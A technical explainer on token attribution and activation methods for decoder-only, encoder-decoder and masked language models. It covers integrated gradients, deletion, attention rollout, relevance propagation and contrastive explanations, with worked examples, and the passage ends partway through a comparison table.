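# Attribution and activation recording for encoder-decoder and masked language models, compared with autoregressive generation

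## Three kinds of language model and how they are examined

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. It works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Nearly all current language models are Transformers, which keep one vector, or state, for each token position and update it through a stack of layers. Positions exchange information only through attention. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) writes attention in simplified form as $y_i = \sum_j w_{ij} x_j$, so the new vector at position $i$ is a weighted average of the vectors at the positions it attends to. A mask sets some of the weights $w_{ij}$ to zero. Language models differ in which weights the mask sets to zero and in what they learned to predict.

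Decoder-only models, the design behind GPT, Llama and most chat assistants, write text from left to right. Encoder-decoder models read the whole input before they write anything, which suits translation and speech recognition. OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper has this design, and in 2025 Google added a general-purpose family, T5Gemma, built from its decoder-only Gemma models. Masked models, of which BERT is the best known, fill gaps in a text. In 2026 they are used mainly for search, retrieval and classification, often in updated versions such as ModernBERT, released in December 2024.

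Explanation tools built for one model design do not always work on another. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compared several tools on BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA-3, but left ALTI-Logit out of the BERT tests. ALTI-Logit was designed for autoregressive models, which write left to right, and for a different placement of the normalization layers than BERT's, so adapting it would have taken a substantial redesign.

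### Continuing a sentence: decoder-only models

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) uses the unfinished sentence "The key to the cabinets" as an example. Given this text, a decoder-only model computes a logit, or raw score, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. If the model handles English agreement, "is" gets a higher probability than "are", because the verb agrees with "key" rather than the nearer noun "cabinets".

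An autoregressive model predicts a distribution $P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$ over the next token, which can depend on every earlier token but on no later ones. The causal mask enforces this by letting each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. To generate longer text, a program picks a token from the distribution, appends it to the input and runs the model again.

Training uses the same task, adjusting the weights to make the actual next token more probable at each position in a very large body of text. Because the causal mask hides later tokens, a single pass over a text yields a usable prediction at every position.

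### Translating a sentence: encoder-decoder models

A decoder-only model can also translate. Raffel and colleagues describe joining everything into one sequence, "translate English to German: That is good. target:", and letting the model continue with "Das ist gut." The causal mask then also applies to the English words, so the vector at "That" cannot depend on the later word "good".

An encoder-decoder model avoids this with two stacks of layers. The encoder processes the source, here "translate English to German: That is good.", without a causal mask and produces one final state per source token. The decoder generates the German under a causal mask. Each decoder layer also has cross-attention, which lets decoder positions attend to the encoder's final states.

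A single prediction now rests on two texts. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, write the probability of a whole translation $y$ of a source $x$ as

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x),$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the prefix, the output tokens already written. When the model predicts "ist", it can use the entire source and a prefix that consists of a start marker and "Das". When it predicts "Das", the prefix holds only the start marker. Ferrando and colleagues complain that most earlier explanations of translation models covered the source alone, which leaves half of the possible influences unexamined.

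T5, introduced by Raffel and colleagues, learned mainly by filling in missing spans of text. The training procedure drops 15% of the tokens at random and replaces each consecutive run of dropped tokens with one sentinel, a numbered placeholder token. For the sentence "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week.", the encoder receives "Thank you (sentinel 1) me to your party (sentinel 2) week." The decoder's target is "(sentinel 1) for inviting (sentinel 2) last (sentinel 3)", where the last sentinel marks the end. Training uses teacher forcing, which means that at each step the decoder receives the correct preceding target tokens rather than its own predictions, so one pass scores all the output steps.

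This history matters when explaining a T5 model that has only been pretrained. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021) points out that a version such as T5.1.1, trained only on span filling, was never trained on an input without sentinels, and that every training target began with a sentinel. An ordinary sentence is therefore an unusual input for such a model, and an odd attribution may reflect this mismatch more than how the model processes language. It makes sense to check how a given version was trained before interpreting its outputs.

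### Filling a blank: masked models

BERT has only an encoder. For the sentence "my dog is hairy", a user can replace "dog" with the mask token, a special vocabulary entry that marks a blank, and the model returns a probability for every token that could fill it. The prediction can depend on "my" to the left, "is hairy" to the right, and the blank's own position. BERT does not continue a prefix or write tokens in order. If a sentence has two blanks, one pass gives a separate distribution for each, and neither depends on the word that eventually fills the other. Masked diffusion models write whole texts by filling blanks this way over repeated rounds.

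*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) explains why the blank, or mask token, is necessary. Without it, attention in both directions would let each word influence its own prediction through the other positions, making the task trivial. The procedure selects 15% of the token positions for prediction. It replaces 80% of the selected tokens with the mask token and 10% with a random token, and leaves the remaining 10% unchanged. A passage of 200 tokens therefore has on average 30 predictions: 24 at mask tokens, 3 at random tokens and 3 at unchanged tokens. The random and unchanged tokens reduce the mismatch between this training and later fine-tuning (further training for a particular task), where the mask token never occurs.

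BERT's second training task was to predict whether one passage followed another in the original document, using the final state of a special token at the start of the input. Classifiers built on BERT generally use the same state, but Devlin and colleagues warn that it is not a meaningful summary of the sentence without fine-tuning.

### Which positions can attend to which

| Attention layer | Example model | A position can attend to | In the example sentences |
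|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention, decoder-only | GPT-2 | itself and earlier positions | "cabinets" to "key"; never "key" to "cabinets" |
| Encoder self-attention | T5 | every source position | "That" to "good", and "good" to "That" |
| Decoder self-attention | T5 | itself and earlier output positions | "Das" to the start marker and itself; never to "ist" |
| Cross-attention | T5 | every source position, through the encoder's final states | "Das" to "That", "is" and "good" |
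| Self-attention, masked model | BERT | every position on both sides | the blank to "my", "is" and "hairy" |

The table describes a single layer, but two consequences appear only when the layers are combined. First, an encoder's final state at "good" already contains information from "That" and from the instruction to translate, so a large cross-attention weight on that state is not a weight on the word "good" alone. Second, a decoder predicts "ist" from the state one position earlier, at "Das", while BERT predicts a blank from the state at the blank itself. A script written for GPT-2 will therefore read the wrong vector in BERT unless it corrects for this offset.

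Changing only the attention mask can alter what a model computes. Raffel and colleagues trained two single-stack models with the same number of parameters, the same amount of computation and the same gap-filling objective. One used a causal mask throughout. The other, a "prefix language model", allowed attention in both directions over the input ("prefix" here means the input, not the output so far). On SQuAD, a question-answering test, the causal model gave exactly the right answer 61.14% of the time and the prefix language model 78.94%. These were small fine-tuned models from 2019, so the gap is weak evidence about large decoder-only systems today.

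### Methods of attribution

An attribution divides one number, the explained score, among the tokens allowed to receive credit (the eligible tokens). For "The key to the cabinets", the explained score might be the logit of "is" minus the logit of "are"; Arras and colleagues use this kind of difference between two verb forms. When a model generates a longer text, the calculation repeats at each output step and produces a matrix with a score for every pair of input token and output token, as Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2023) describe in *Inseq*, the paper on their software library for explaining text generation. Below, $F$ is the explained score and $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$, the vector that represents the token at the model's input.

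Gradient times input is the method that takes the least compute, with one forward and one backward pass. The gradient $\partial F / \partial x_i$ measures how fast the score changes with small changes in the embedding, and the attribution is its dot product with the embedding, $a_i = x_i \cdot \partial F/\partial x_i$. In a linear model without a constant term, the attributions add up to the score exactly. In other models, their sum can be far from the score. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so the attribution to $x$ is zero, although the whole output depends on it.

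Integrated gradients, the remedy that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, collects gradients along a straight line from a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for absent information, to the actual input $x$. With $k$ running over the coordinates of each embedding, the attribution of token $i$ is

$$a_i = \sum_k (x_{ik} - x'_{ik}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_{ik}} \, d\alpha .$$

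The attributions satisfy completeness: $\sum_i a_i = F(x) - F(x')$. For the flat function above, with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 over half the line and 0 over the other half. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in output.

Software approximates the integral with a sum over $m$ steps. In this example the sum falls short, giving 0.9 with 20 steps and 0.98 with 100. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5%. They advise users to compare the sum of the attributions with the change in score and add steps if the two disagree. For a translation system of the older recurrent type, they needed 100 to 1,000 steps. Their baseline for that system set all token embeddings to zero except those of the start and end markers, which kept their actual values, so their attributions were zero.

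Completeness requires the attributions to sum to the change in the output, but it doesn't determine how to divide that change among the inputs. Suppose $F = \min(x_1, x_2)$, the baseline is $(0,0)$ and the input is $(1,3)$. Integrated gradients assigns the whole change of 1 to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value along the straight path from the baseline to the input. A method from cooperative game theory, which averages over the two orders of switching the inputs on, assigns one half to each. Both results satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one to the other is somewhat subjective.

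Deletion needs no gradients. It removes or replaces one token, runs the model again and records the drop in the explained score, so an input of $n$ tokens takes $n+1$ forward passes. Abnar and Zuidema, for example, substitute a token that means "unknown word". The scores need not add up to the total change in the output. With the minimum function just described, setting either input to zero lowers the output by 1, so the scores sum to 2 although the total change is 1. If two tokens carry the same information, deleting either may change nothing, and both then score zero. Deleting a token can also produce a text unlike anything in the training data, in which case the drop partly measures the model's reaction to unusual input.

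Attention rollout uses only the attention weights. Abnar and Zuidema average the weights over the attention heads, the parallel attention units in a layer, to get a matrix $A$. Each layer also adds its input to its output through a residual connection, which they represent by averaging $A$ with the identity matrix: $\hat{A} = 0.5A + 0.5I$. The product of these matrices over all layers estimates how much of each input token reaches each final position. In a six-layer model without a causal mask, trained to predict whether a verb is singular or plural, the rank correlation with deletion scores at the last layer was 0.71 for rollout and 0.29 for raw attention. On a small BERT variant trained for sentiment, the correlation with gradients was poor for both, at 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention.

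Rollout does not explain a particular output score, so it gives the same attribution for "is" and "are". It also leaves out the normalization layers and the feed-forward layers that follow attention, a limitation that *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) notes. Its results also depend on the mask, even when the words are the same. For example, suppose there are two tokens and 12 layers in which every position spreads its attention equally over the positions it can attend to. Without a causal mask, rollout gives each token about half of the credit at the second position. With a causal mask, the second token keeps only $0.75^{12}$, about 3%, and the first gets 97%. Abnar and Zuidema warn of this bias towards early tokens and recommend correcting for the number of positions that each token can attend to. Encoder-decoder models need a further extension to handle cross-attention.

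Relevance propagation starts from the logit and passes it down through the network, layer by layer, in proportion to what each unit contributed. If two inputs contribute 4 and −1 to a unit with value 3, and that unit holds relevance 6, the inputs receive 8 and −2. The total stays at 6, a property called conservation. Attention and normalization break conservation under the plain gradient rules. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) restores it by treating the attention weights, and the scaling factor in each normalization layer, as constants. As a result, tokens receive no relevance for determining where the attention went. A later variant, AttnLRP, passes relevance back through the attention weights, but Arras and colleagues note that it loses exact conservation at the softmax step.

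Biases, the constant terms in the layers, also absorb some relevance. Arras and colleagues suggest testing the code by setting all biases to zero and checking that the token scores sum to the logit. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) proves that conservation also fails if a model adds position embeddings at its input and the analyst ignores their share of the relevance. BERT adds them there, whereas T5 introduces position inside the attention layers, so the same code can lose relevance in BERT but not in T5.

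All of these methods assume something about what it means for a feature to be absent or how credit should be distributed. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method makes such assumptions and that studies should report them. They cite Krishna and colleagues' comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

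### Working with internal states

Attribution scores input tokens, while three other techniques work with the model's intermediate states. Activation recording saves the vectors that chosen layers produce during a run, usually with hooks, which are small functions that the software calls whenever a layer finishes. A vocabulary readout turns an intermediate state into token predictions using the model's later components, such as its final normalization and output layer. Activation patching replaces a state in one run with the state recorded in another and measures how much the output changes.

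## Deciding what an attribution should explain

Given the prompt "Translate to French: 'The dog is black.'", a decoder-only model writes "Le chien est noir." Someone who asks why it wrote "noir" could be asking why it wrote an adjective or why it wrote that particular one. The French prefix "Le chien est" made an adjective likely, and the English word "black" determined which adjective. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) applies integrated gradients to this example with different settings. Most of the credit goes to "Le chien est" when both the prompt and the prefix can receive it, and to "black" when only the prompt can.

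Nguyen concludes that attribution scores for generated text have no fixed meaning until the analyst has made five choices, and calls a full statement of them an Attribution Contract. The analyst chooses the explained score, such as the log-probability of "noir", and the output it belongs to, which can be a single token or a whole sentence. The analyst also specifies the generation process, the steps by which the model arrives at its output. The last two choices are which tokens are eligible for credit and which stay fixed. A fixed token keeps its actual embedding throughout the calculation, so it still influences the prediction, but the method never deletes it or moves it towards the baseline, and it receives no credit.

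The table applies the five choices to the question of which input words support one predicted word. BERT's example is "my dog is hairy" with a blank in place of "dog".

| Choice | Decoder-only model | T5 | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained score | log-probability of "noir" | log-probability of "noir" | log-probability of "dog" at the blank |
| Held fixed | the prefix "Le chien est" | the start marker and "Le chien est", in the decoder | the mask token and the special tokens at both ends |
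| Output | the fourth French word | the fourth French word | the word at the blank |
| Generation process | left to right, in the same sequence as the prompt | the encoder reads the source, then the decoder writes left to right | one pass, with nothing written |
| Eligible tokens | the instruction and the English sentence | the instruction and the English sentence, in the encoder | "my", "is" and "hairy" |

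The analyst can instead ask what helped the model predict the next token, wherever that help came from, by moving "Le chien est" from the second row to the last. BERT has no prefix, so the analyst does not face this choice for a single blank.

Existing tools make these choices differently, often implicitly. According to Nguyen, Captum's interface for generative models and Inseq typically explain one next token and can credit the prefix. ContextCite explains the probability of a whole response and can credit only parts of the supplied context. CAGE can also credit the model's earlier output. Two of these tools can therefore disagree about the same text without either being wrong.

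### Credit that goes to the prefix

Nguyen measured how much credit the prefix takes in practice. The model was OLMoE-1B-7B, a decoder-only mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. It answered 120 questions from the Natural Questions dataset in at most 16 tokens each. For every answer token, integrated gradients divided the token's logit among everything before it, with embeddings of zero as the baseline. Nguyen then added up the absolute attributions in each part of the input:

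| Part of the input | Share of attribution |
|---|---|
| Chat-template tokens | 36% |
| Generated prefix | 29% |
| Question | 25% |
| System prompt | 10% |

The prefix received slightly more attribution than the question. Much of the template's share went to the beginning-of-text token, which receives a lot of attention but carries no content. These are shares of the total attribution, not of the actual change in the logit, because completeness held poorly in this model. They also depend on answer length. The prefix is empty at the first step and can receive no attribution there, so long answers could give a quite different split.

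Nguyen warns against treating such a result as evidence about the prompt, an error the paper calls the self-attribution fallacy. Suppose a model inserts a false word when summarizing a document, and an attribution for that word gives most of the credit to the preceding words of the summary and little to the document. The document may still have played a part, because the calculation only showed which tokens helped predict the next one, and the preceding words nearly always do. To find out which part of the document supports the false word, the analyst has to hold the summary's earlier words fixed and divide the credit among the document's tokens. The choice of attribution also affects the repair, since the first directs attention to how the model continues its own text and the second to a passage in the document.

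Deleting the prefix scores from a finished attribution is not always enough, because fixing the prefix during the calculation can also change the ranking of the prompt tokens. Nguyen repeated the calculation with each prefix token's baseline set to its actual embedding, which makes its attribution zero. The rank correlation between the original and new rankings of the prompt tokens was 0.63, and on average only 56% of the five highest-ranked tokens were the same.

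Holding the prefix fixed can change how the prompt inputs rank. Let the explained score be $F = x_1 y + x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ belong to the prompt and $y$ to the prefix. All baselines are 0, and the actual values are $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0.8$ and $y = 1$. If all three inputs can receive attribution, integrated gradients splits the product equally and gives 0.5 to $x_1$, 0.5 to $y$ and 0.8 to $x_2$. If $y$ is fixed at 1, $x_1$ gets 1 and $x_2$ still gets 0.8, so $x_1$ now ranks above $x_2$. The attributions then sum to the prompt's contribution given this prefix.

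Gradient times input would give $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0.8 in both cases, because it uses only the gradient at the actual input. Deleting one token at a time gives the same two scores. With these methods, an analyst can score every token and ignore the prefix afterwards. With methods that change many tokens together, such as integrated gradients, the analyst has to decide how to treat the prefix before computing the scores.

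### What a separate encoder changes

In a decoder-only model, the prompt and the prefix form one sequence, so an attribution is a single row of scores with no boundary between the two unless the analyst adds one. T5 takes the source and the prefix as separate inputs, so software can return a separate table for each. This makes it harder to overlook the scores assigned to the model's own earlier output, but readers can still mistake a low source share for proof that the source did not matter.

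In an example from Sarti and colleagues, the encoder-decoder translation model M2M-100 translated "The teacher loses her job" into Dutch as "De leraar verliest zijn baan", which turns "her" into "his". For the wrong pronoun "zijn", gradient times input gave "her" 0.21, the prefix word "leraar" (male teacher) 0.13, and "teacher" only 0.03. But "teacher" had the largest source score, 0.20, when the model chose "leraar", so it could have influenced the pronoun through that earlier choice. An attribution for "zijn" with the prefix fixed leaves out this route, so the source scores alone may understate how much "teacher" contributed to the error.

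Default settings can leave the prefix out of an attribution. For encoder-decoder models, Inseq attributes each output token only to the source unless the user turns on `attribute_target`. For gradient methods, its default display also rescales the scores for each output token to sum to one, so without this option the source scores sum to one even if the prefix had most of the influence on that token. Decoder-only models have no such option, and Inseq attributes each output token to both the prompt and the prefix. Comparing GPT-2 and T5 with the same default command will therefore show a difference that comes from the settings.

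Encoder-decoder models also require a decision about how to treat special tokens. In *What Triggers my Model?*, Hackenbuchner, Tezcan and Daems (2025) studied an English-German translation model and found the source's end-of-sentence token among the highest-scoring tokens. They were interested in content words, so they removed that token, punctuation and articles after rescaling the scores to sum to one. The remaining scores therefore no longer summed to one, and a reader who sees only the remaining words cannot tell how much credit went to the end-of-sentence token.

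### Logit, log-probability or probability

Even with one output token and the same eligible tokens, the choice of score matters. Let $z_v$ be the logit of vocabulary item $v$, and $p_v$ its probability. For the target token $t$,

$$\log p_t = z_t - \log \sum_v e^{z_v}, \qquad \nabla \log p_t = \nabla z_t - \sum_v p_v \nabla z_v .$$

The gradient of the target's log-probability is the gradient of its logit minus the probability-weighted average of the gradients of all logits. An input token that raises every logit by 2 therefore gets credit for the target's logit but none for its log-probability, since the probabilities do not change.

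In Nguyen's experiment, the prompt-token rankings for the logit and the log-probability had a rank correlation of 0.57. The correlation was 0.62 between the logit and the probability, and 0.47 between the log-probability and the probability. A higher log-probability always means a higher probability, and their gradients at any single input differ only by a common factor, $\nabla p_t = p_t \nabla \log p_t$, so gradient times input would rank the tokens identically for both. Integrated gradients can rank them differently because it adds up gradients along a path on which $p_t$ changes, and the probability version gives more weight to the parts of the path where the target is already likely.

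The formulas apply equally to T5 and BERT, but Nguyen's correlations come from one decoder-only model and one method. They are a reason to report which score was explained, but they can't be used to estimate how much the ranking would change in another model. They also matter when comparing tools, because Inseq explains the probability by default, while many studies explain the logit.

### The model's own output or a reference

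An analyst can explain the text a model wrote or a text written by somebody else. Suppose an encoder-decoder model translates "That is good" as "Das ist gut", while the reference translation is "Das ist schön". To explain "schön" in the reference, the analyst feeds the decoder "Das ist" (teacher forcing) and attributes the log-probability of "schön". The result shows which tokens make "schön" more or less likely, but it doesn't explain a choice the model made, because the model wrote "gut".

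The difference grows when the texts diverge early. If the reference starts with "Dies" instead of "Das", every later step has a prefix that the model would not have produced. This unfamiliar beginning may affect both the model's predictions for "ist" and "gut" and the attributions. Vamvas and Sennrich (2021), in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, describe a related problem with tests that compare two nearly identical sentences. These tests predict a model's behaviour in use only if the test sentences resemble what the model writes. They recommend building the pairs from machine-generated text rather than human references, and built an English-German test set this way. Sarti and colleagues repeat the caution for Inseq users who supply their own output text.

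References still let an analyst explain the same words in two models that would have written different translations, or examine a correct word that a model missed. Printing the probability of each supplied token next to its attribution is sensible, because an attribution for a token with a probability of 0.0001 describes a prediction the model would hardly ever make.

With a single masked word, BERT needs no teacher forcing because the input is the same whether the analyst chooses to explain the most probable word or the original one. If the original sentence was "my dog is hairy" and BERT ranks "cat" first for the masked word, an attribution for "dog" explains the support for a word that BERT did not rank first.

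### Explaining a longer span

The output to explain is often a phrase or a sentence. For a decoder that generates text left to right, with or without a separate encoder, the natural score is $\log P(y \mid x)$, the log-probability of the whole output given the source or prompt. This is the sum of the log-probabilities of the output's tokens.

Nguyen's version of this setting keeps the entire output fixed and attributes it only to the prompt. This avoids treating "chien" both as part of the output to explain and as an input to the prediction of "noir".

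Under teacher forcing, one pass computes all the terms of the sum. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients of its terms, so with gradient times input or integrated gradients, the credit of input token $i$ is $a_i = \sum_t a_i^{(t)}$, where $a_i^{(t)}$ is its credit at step $t$. Raw logits are a poor choice here because their sum across steps is not the log-probability of the text.

Suppose removing "black" lowers the probability of "noir" from 0.90 to 0.02 and doesn't change the probabilities of the other French words. The score for the span falls by $\ln(0.90/0.02)$, about 3.8. Suppose removing "dog" lowers the probability of "chien" from 0.90 to 0.01, a fall of 4.5 in the score, and changes the scores of the other words by 0.4 in total. Then "dog" ranks above "black" for the sentence, although "black" matters far more for "noir". A few output words with large changes can account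 for nearly all of a span score, so the scores for the separate steps are worth keeping.

If the software rescales the credit at each step to sum to one before adding the steps together, every output word counts equally, even a full stop that was certain. The total is then an average of separate explanations rather than an attribution of $\log P(y \mid x)$. After removing an input token, the analyst should rescore the original output instead of letting the model generate a new one, because a new text would have a different score to explain.

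The boundaries of the span also affect which tokens can receive credit. In *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (2025), a study of gender-neutral translation, the models wrote a label for the English sentence and then the translation. The paper explains the two parts separately with AttnLRP and counts the label as context for the translation, since the label always came first. For the translation, it leaves out the chat-template tokens and the source sentence because their contributions were always the largest and would have obscured the rest. This works for comparing guidelines and examples within the prompt, but it doesn't measure how much the guidelines mattered relative to the sentence being translated.

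BERT has no corresponding left-to-right sum, because it predicts several blanks independently. A pseudo-log-likelihood instead masks each token in turn.

### Why this token and not that one

A single token can be a poor target because its prediction involves many decisions at once. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, give GPT-2 the text "Can you stop the dog from", which it continues with "barking". Gradient times input gives the most credit to "from". That word calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but this doesn't explain why the model predicted "barking" rather than "crying" or "walking". When Yin and Neubig ask why the model predicted "barking" instead of "crying", the credit moves to "dog". With "walking" as the alternative, it moves to "stop".

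The explained score is now the logit difference $F = z_t - z_f$, where $t$ is the target and $f$ is the alternative, called the foil. The earlier example used such a difference between "is" and "are". Gradient times input and deletion work on this score as on any other. Converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts the same term from both tokens' logits, so the term cancels and $z_t - z_f = \log p_t - \log p_f$. The choice between logit and log-probability, which reordered the tokens in Nguyen's experiment, therefore no longer affects the attribution.

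Yin and Neubig tested the idea on pairs of English sentences that differ in one grammatical point. For each pair, they used a rule to identify the word that determines the correct form, then checked how high that word ranked in the attribution. The score is the mean of one divided by the rank, so 1 is perfect. For sentences such as "A sketch of lights doesn't appear", gradient times input on GPT-2 scored 0.37, below the 0.49 of random scores, while the contrastive version scored 0.63. For sentences such as "Craig explored that grocery store", where "that" should agree with "store", the contrastive version scored 0.60 and the ordinary version 0.98 on the same model. Here the deciding word was, by their measure, next to the target, where ordinary gradient times input tends to give high scores anyway. In most cases, the advantage of the contrastive version grew with the distance between the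 two words.

They also asked ten graduate students to guess which of two words GPT-2 preferred. The students were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with ordinary gradient times input, and 65.6% with the contrastive version. The contrastive version's added benefit was small, and it was measured on word pairs chosen to be easy to confuse.

In translation, the contrast often concerns something absent from the source. Yin and Neubig's English-French model translates "I ordered a new vase and it arrived today" and has to choose between "il" and "elle" for "it", although the English sentence has no grammatical gender. With "elle" as the foil, the words "nouveau vase", which the model has already generated, receive credit because they are masculine. A study that attributes the choice only to source tokens would miss this evidence. There are only a handful of these translation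 examples, and they have no measured success rate.

Hackenbuchner and colleagues applied contrastive attribution to translations of 60 English sentences that leave a person's gender open. The translation model chose the masculine form in 88.3% of them. The researchers wrote a second German version of each translation with the opposite gender and explained the first token that differed, often the article ("der" against "die"). The two versions have the same prefix only up to that token, so a later comparison would mix the gender choice with its consequences. They examined source words only. In 83% of cases, the highest-scoring words matched words that at least one of 20 annotators had marked as influencing their own impression. When a match required at least two annotators, the figure was 68%. This is evidence of plausibility, and the researchers do not claim faithfulness. Hackenbuchner et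 al. (2026) have since extended the approach to two target languages.

The scale of the difference matters more than it may seem. Inseq's ready-made contrastive score subtracts probabilities, not logits. Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *The Unheard Alternative*, point out that this hardly differs from the ordinary explanation when the target is much more probable than the foil. They propose explaining the target's share of the two probabilities, $p_t/(p_t + p_f)$. Suppose the target has a probability of 0.80 and the foil 0.004. Removing input A makes both four times less likely, while removing input B shifts probability from the target to the foil:

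| Explained score | All inputs present | Fall without A | Fall without B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target probability | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Target minus foil probability | 0.796 | 0.597 | 0.396 |
| Target's share of the two | 0.995 | 0 | 0.245 |
| Target minus foil logit | 5.3 | 0 | 4.2 |

Without A, the two words have probabilities 0.20 and 0.001, and without B they have 0.60 and 0.20. Only B affects the choice between the words, yet the probability difference ranks A higher. The target's share of the two words' combined probability and the logit difference both rank B higher. They agree because the share is the logistic function of the logit difference.

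Conti and colleagues found the same pattern in encoder-decoder models that translate English speech. They masked parts of the audio to explain choices such as "curiosa" over "curioso", the feminine and masculine Italian for "curious". For translation into French, the explanations based on probability differences correlated with the ordinary ones at 0.93, while those based on the target's share correlated at 0.33. When they removed the 5% of the audio that the share-based scores ranked highest, over 70% of feminine forms changed to masculine, counting only cases where the model still produced one of the two forms. Only about 30% of masculine forms changed to feminine, even with more audio removed. Conti and colleagues conjecture that the masculine may be the model's default, not triggered by any particular sound.

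Explaining a logit difference doesn't guarantee a distinctive explanation either. *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2023) compared contrastive and ordinary relevance propagation in models trained to classify biographies by occupation and articles by type of animal. The rank correlation between the two explanations was 0.88 to 0.99 in RoBERTa, a masked model like BERT, 0.70 to 0.86 in GPT-2 and 0.38 to 0.79 in T5. This difference can't be confidently attributed to T5's encoder-decoder design, because the models' outputs also differed. RoBERTa and GPT-2 had a new output layer with one logit for each of the five or eight classes, whereas T5 wrote its answer as text, using its whole vocabulary. A fairer test would give all three models the same kind of output. The two explanations were also more alike when the model was more certain, especially in RoBERTa.

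Contrasting two words is harder when they consist of several tokens. In an example from the Inseq documentation, a tokenizer might split "helpless" and "helpful" into two and three pieces with the same first piece, so comparing only the first tokens would show no difference. One word can also be the beginning of another, as Italian "professore" is of its feminine form, "professoressa". If the model gives the tokens of "professore" a probability of 0.6 but continues them to "professoressa" a quarter of the time, the masculine word has a probability of only 0.45. Conti and colleagues therefore count a word as complete only when a new word or punctuation follows it.

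## Gradient and deletion methods with a source and a prefix

When T5 translates "That is good" as "Das ist gut", its choice of "gut" depends on the source in the encoder and the prefix in the decoder (a start token followed by "Das ist"). Both enter the network as embeddings, so one calculation can score the tokens in both.

### The procedure for one output token

With integrated gradients, the steps for "gut" are:

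1. Fix the output text and feed it to the decoder. The logits at the position of "ist" are the prediction for the next token.
2. Choose the explained score $F$, for example the logit of "gut".
3. Choose a baseline for the source embeddings and another for the prefix embeddings. A token that should stay fixed gets its actual embedding as its baseline.
4. Move both inputs from their baselines to their actual values in small steps, always by the same fraction $\alpha$ of the way. At each step, take the gradient of $F$ with respect to every source and prefix embedding.
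5. Average the gradients for each embedding, multiply each coordinate by its distance from the baseline, and add up the coordinates to get one score per token.
6. Repeat the calculation for the next output token, whose prefix is one token longer.

Let $s_i$ be the embedding of source token $i$, $p_j$ the embedding of prefix token $j$, and let a prime mark a baseline. The two inputs follow the lines $s(\alpha) = s' + \alpha(s - s')$ and $p(\alpha) = p' + \alpha(p - p')$, and the scores are

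$$a_i = \sum_k (s_{ik} - s'_{ik}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(s(\alpha), p(\alpha)\big)}{\partial s_{ik}} \, d\alpha, \qquad b_j = \sum_k (p_{jk} - p'_{jk}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(s(\alpha), p(\alpha)\big)}{\partial p_{jk}} \, d\alpha .$$

Completeness now applies to the source and prefix together: $\sum_i a_i + \sum_j b_j = F(s, p) - F(s', p')$. Gradient times input computes both sets of gradients once, at the actual input.

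Two programming errors are easy to make here. The first is reusing stored encoder output. The gradient reaches the source embeddings only through cross-attention and the encoder, but programs that generate text often run the encoder once and store its output without the information needed for gradients, so reusing it leaves the source without scores. The second is reading the prediction from the wrong decoder position. A quick test is to feed the whole output to the decoder and look at the gradients for tokens after "ist", which must be exactly zero because the causal mask hides those tokens from the prediction of "gut".

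The causal mask also saves computation. For 12 output tokens and 50 steps along the path, a program that treats each token separately needs 600 forward and 600 backward passes. Later output tokens can't affect earlier predictions, so one forward pass over the whole output at each step can produce all 12 predictions, which reduces the forward passes to 50. Each prediction still needs its own gradient at each step, so the number of backward passes stays at 600.

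Step 5 sums the coordinate scores, but many programs combine them differently. By default, Inseq takes the L2 norm, which is the length of the vector of coordinate scores, and then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose one token has coordinate scores of 3 and −4 and another has 1 and 1. Their sums are −1 and 2, which add up to the total change of 1. Their norms are 5 and about 1.4, so Inseq displays 78% for the first token and 22% for the second. The first token lowered the score but appears to be its main support. Inseq can also sum the coordinates, which is necessary for checking completeness.

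### Why both inputs need the same path

Attributing the source and the prefix separately, each with the other held fixed at its actual value, can count the same effect twice. Suppose the output is $f = s \times p$, with source value $s = 2$, prefix value $p = 3$ and both baselines zero. The source and the prefix each receive an attribution of 6, for a total of 12, although $f$ rises by only 6 when both move from their baselines to their actual values.

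On the joint path, the inputs are $2\alpha$ and $3\alpha$. The gradient with respect to $s$ equals $p$, so it rises from 0 to 3 and averages 1.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives the source a score of 3. The gradient with respect to $p$ averages 1, and multiplying by the distance of 3 gives the prefix a score of 3 as well. If the prefix stays at 3 while the source moves, the gradient is 3 throughout and the source gets 6. The prefix also gets 6 if it moves while the source stays at 2.

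| Calculation | Source score | Prefix score | Change that the scores divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both move together | 3 | 3 | $f(2,3) - f(0,0) = 6$ |
| Only the source moves | 6 | none | $f(2,3) - f(0,3) = 6$ |
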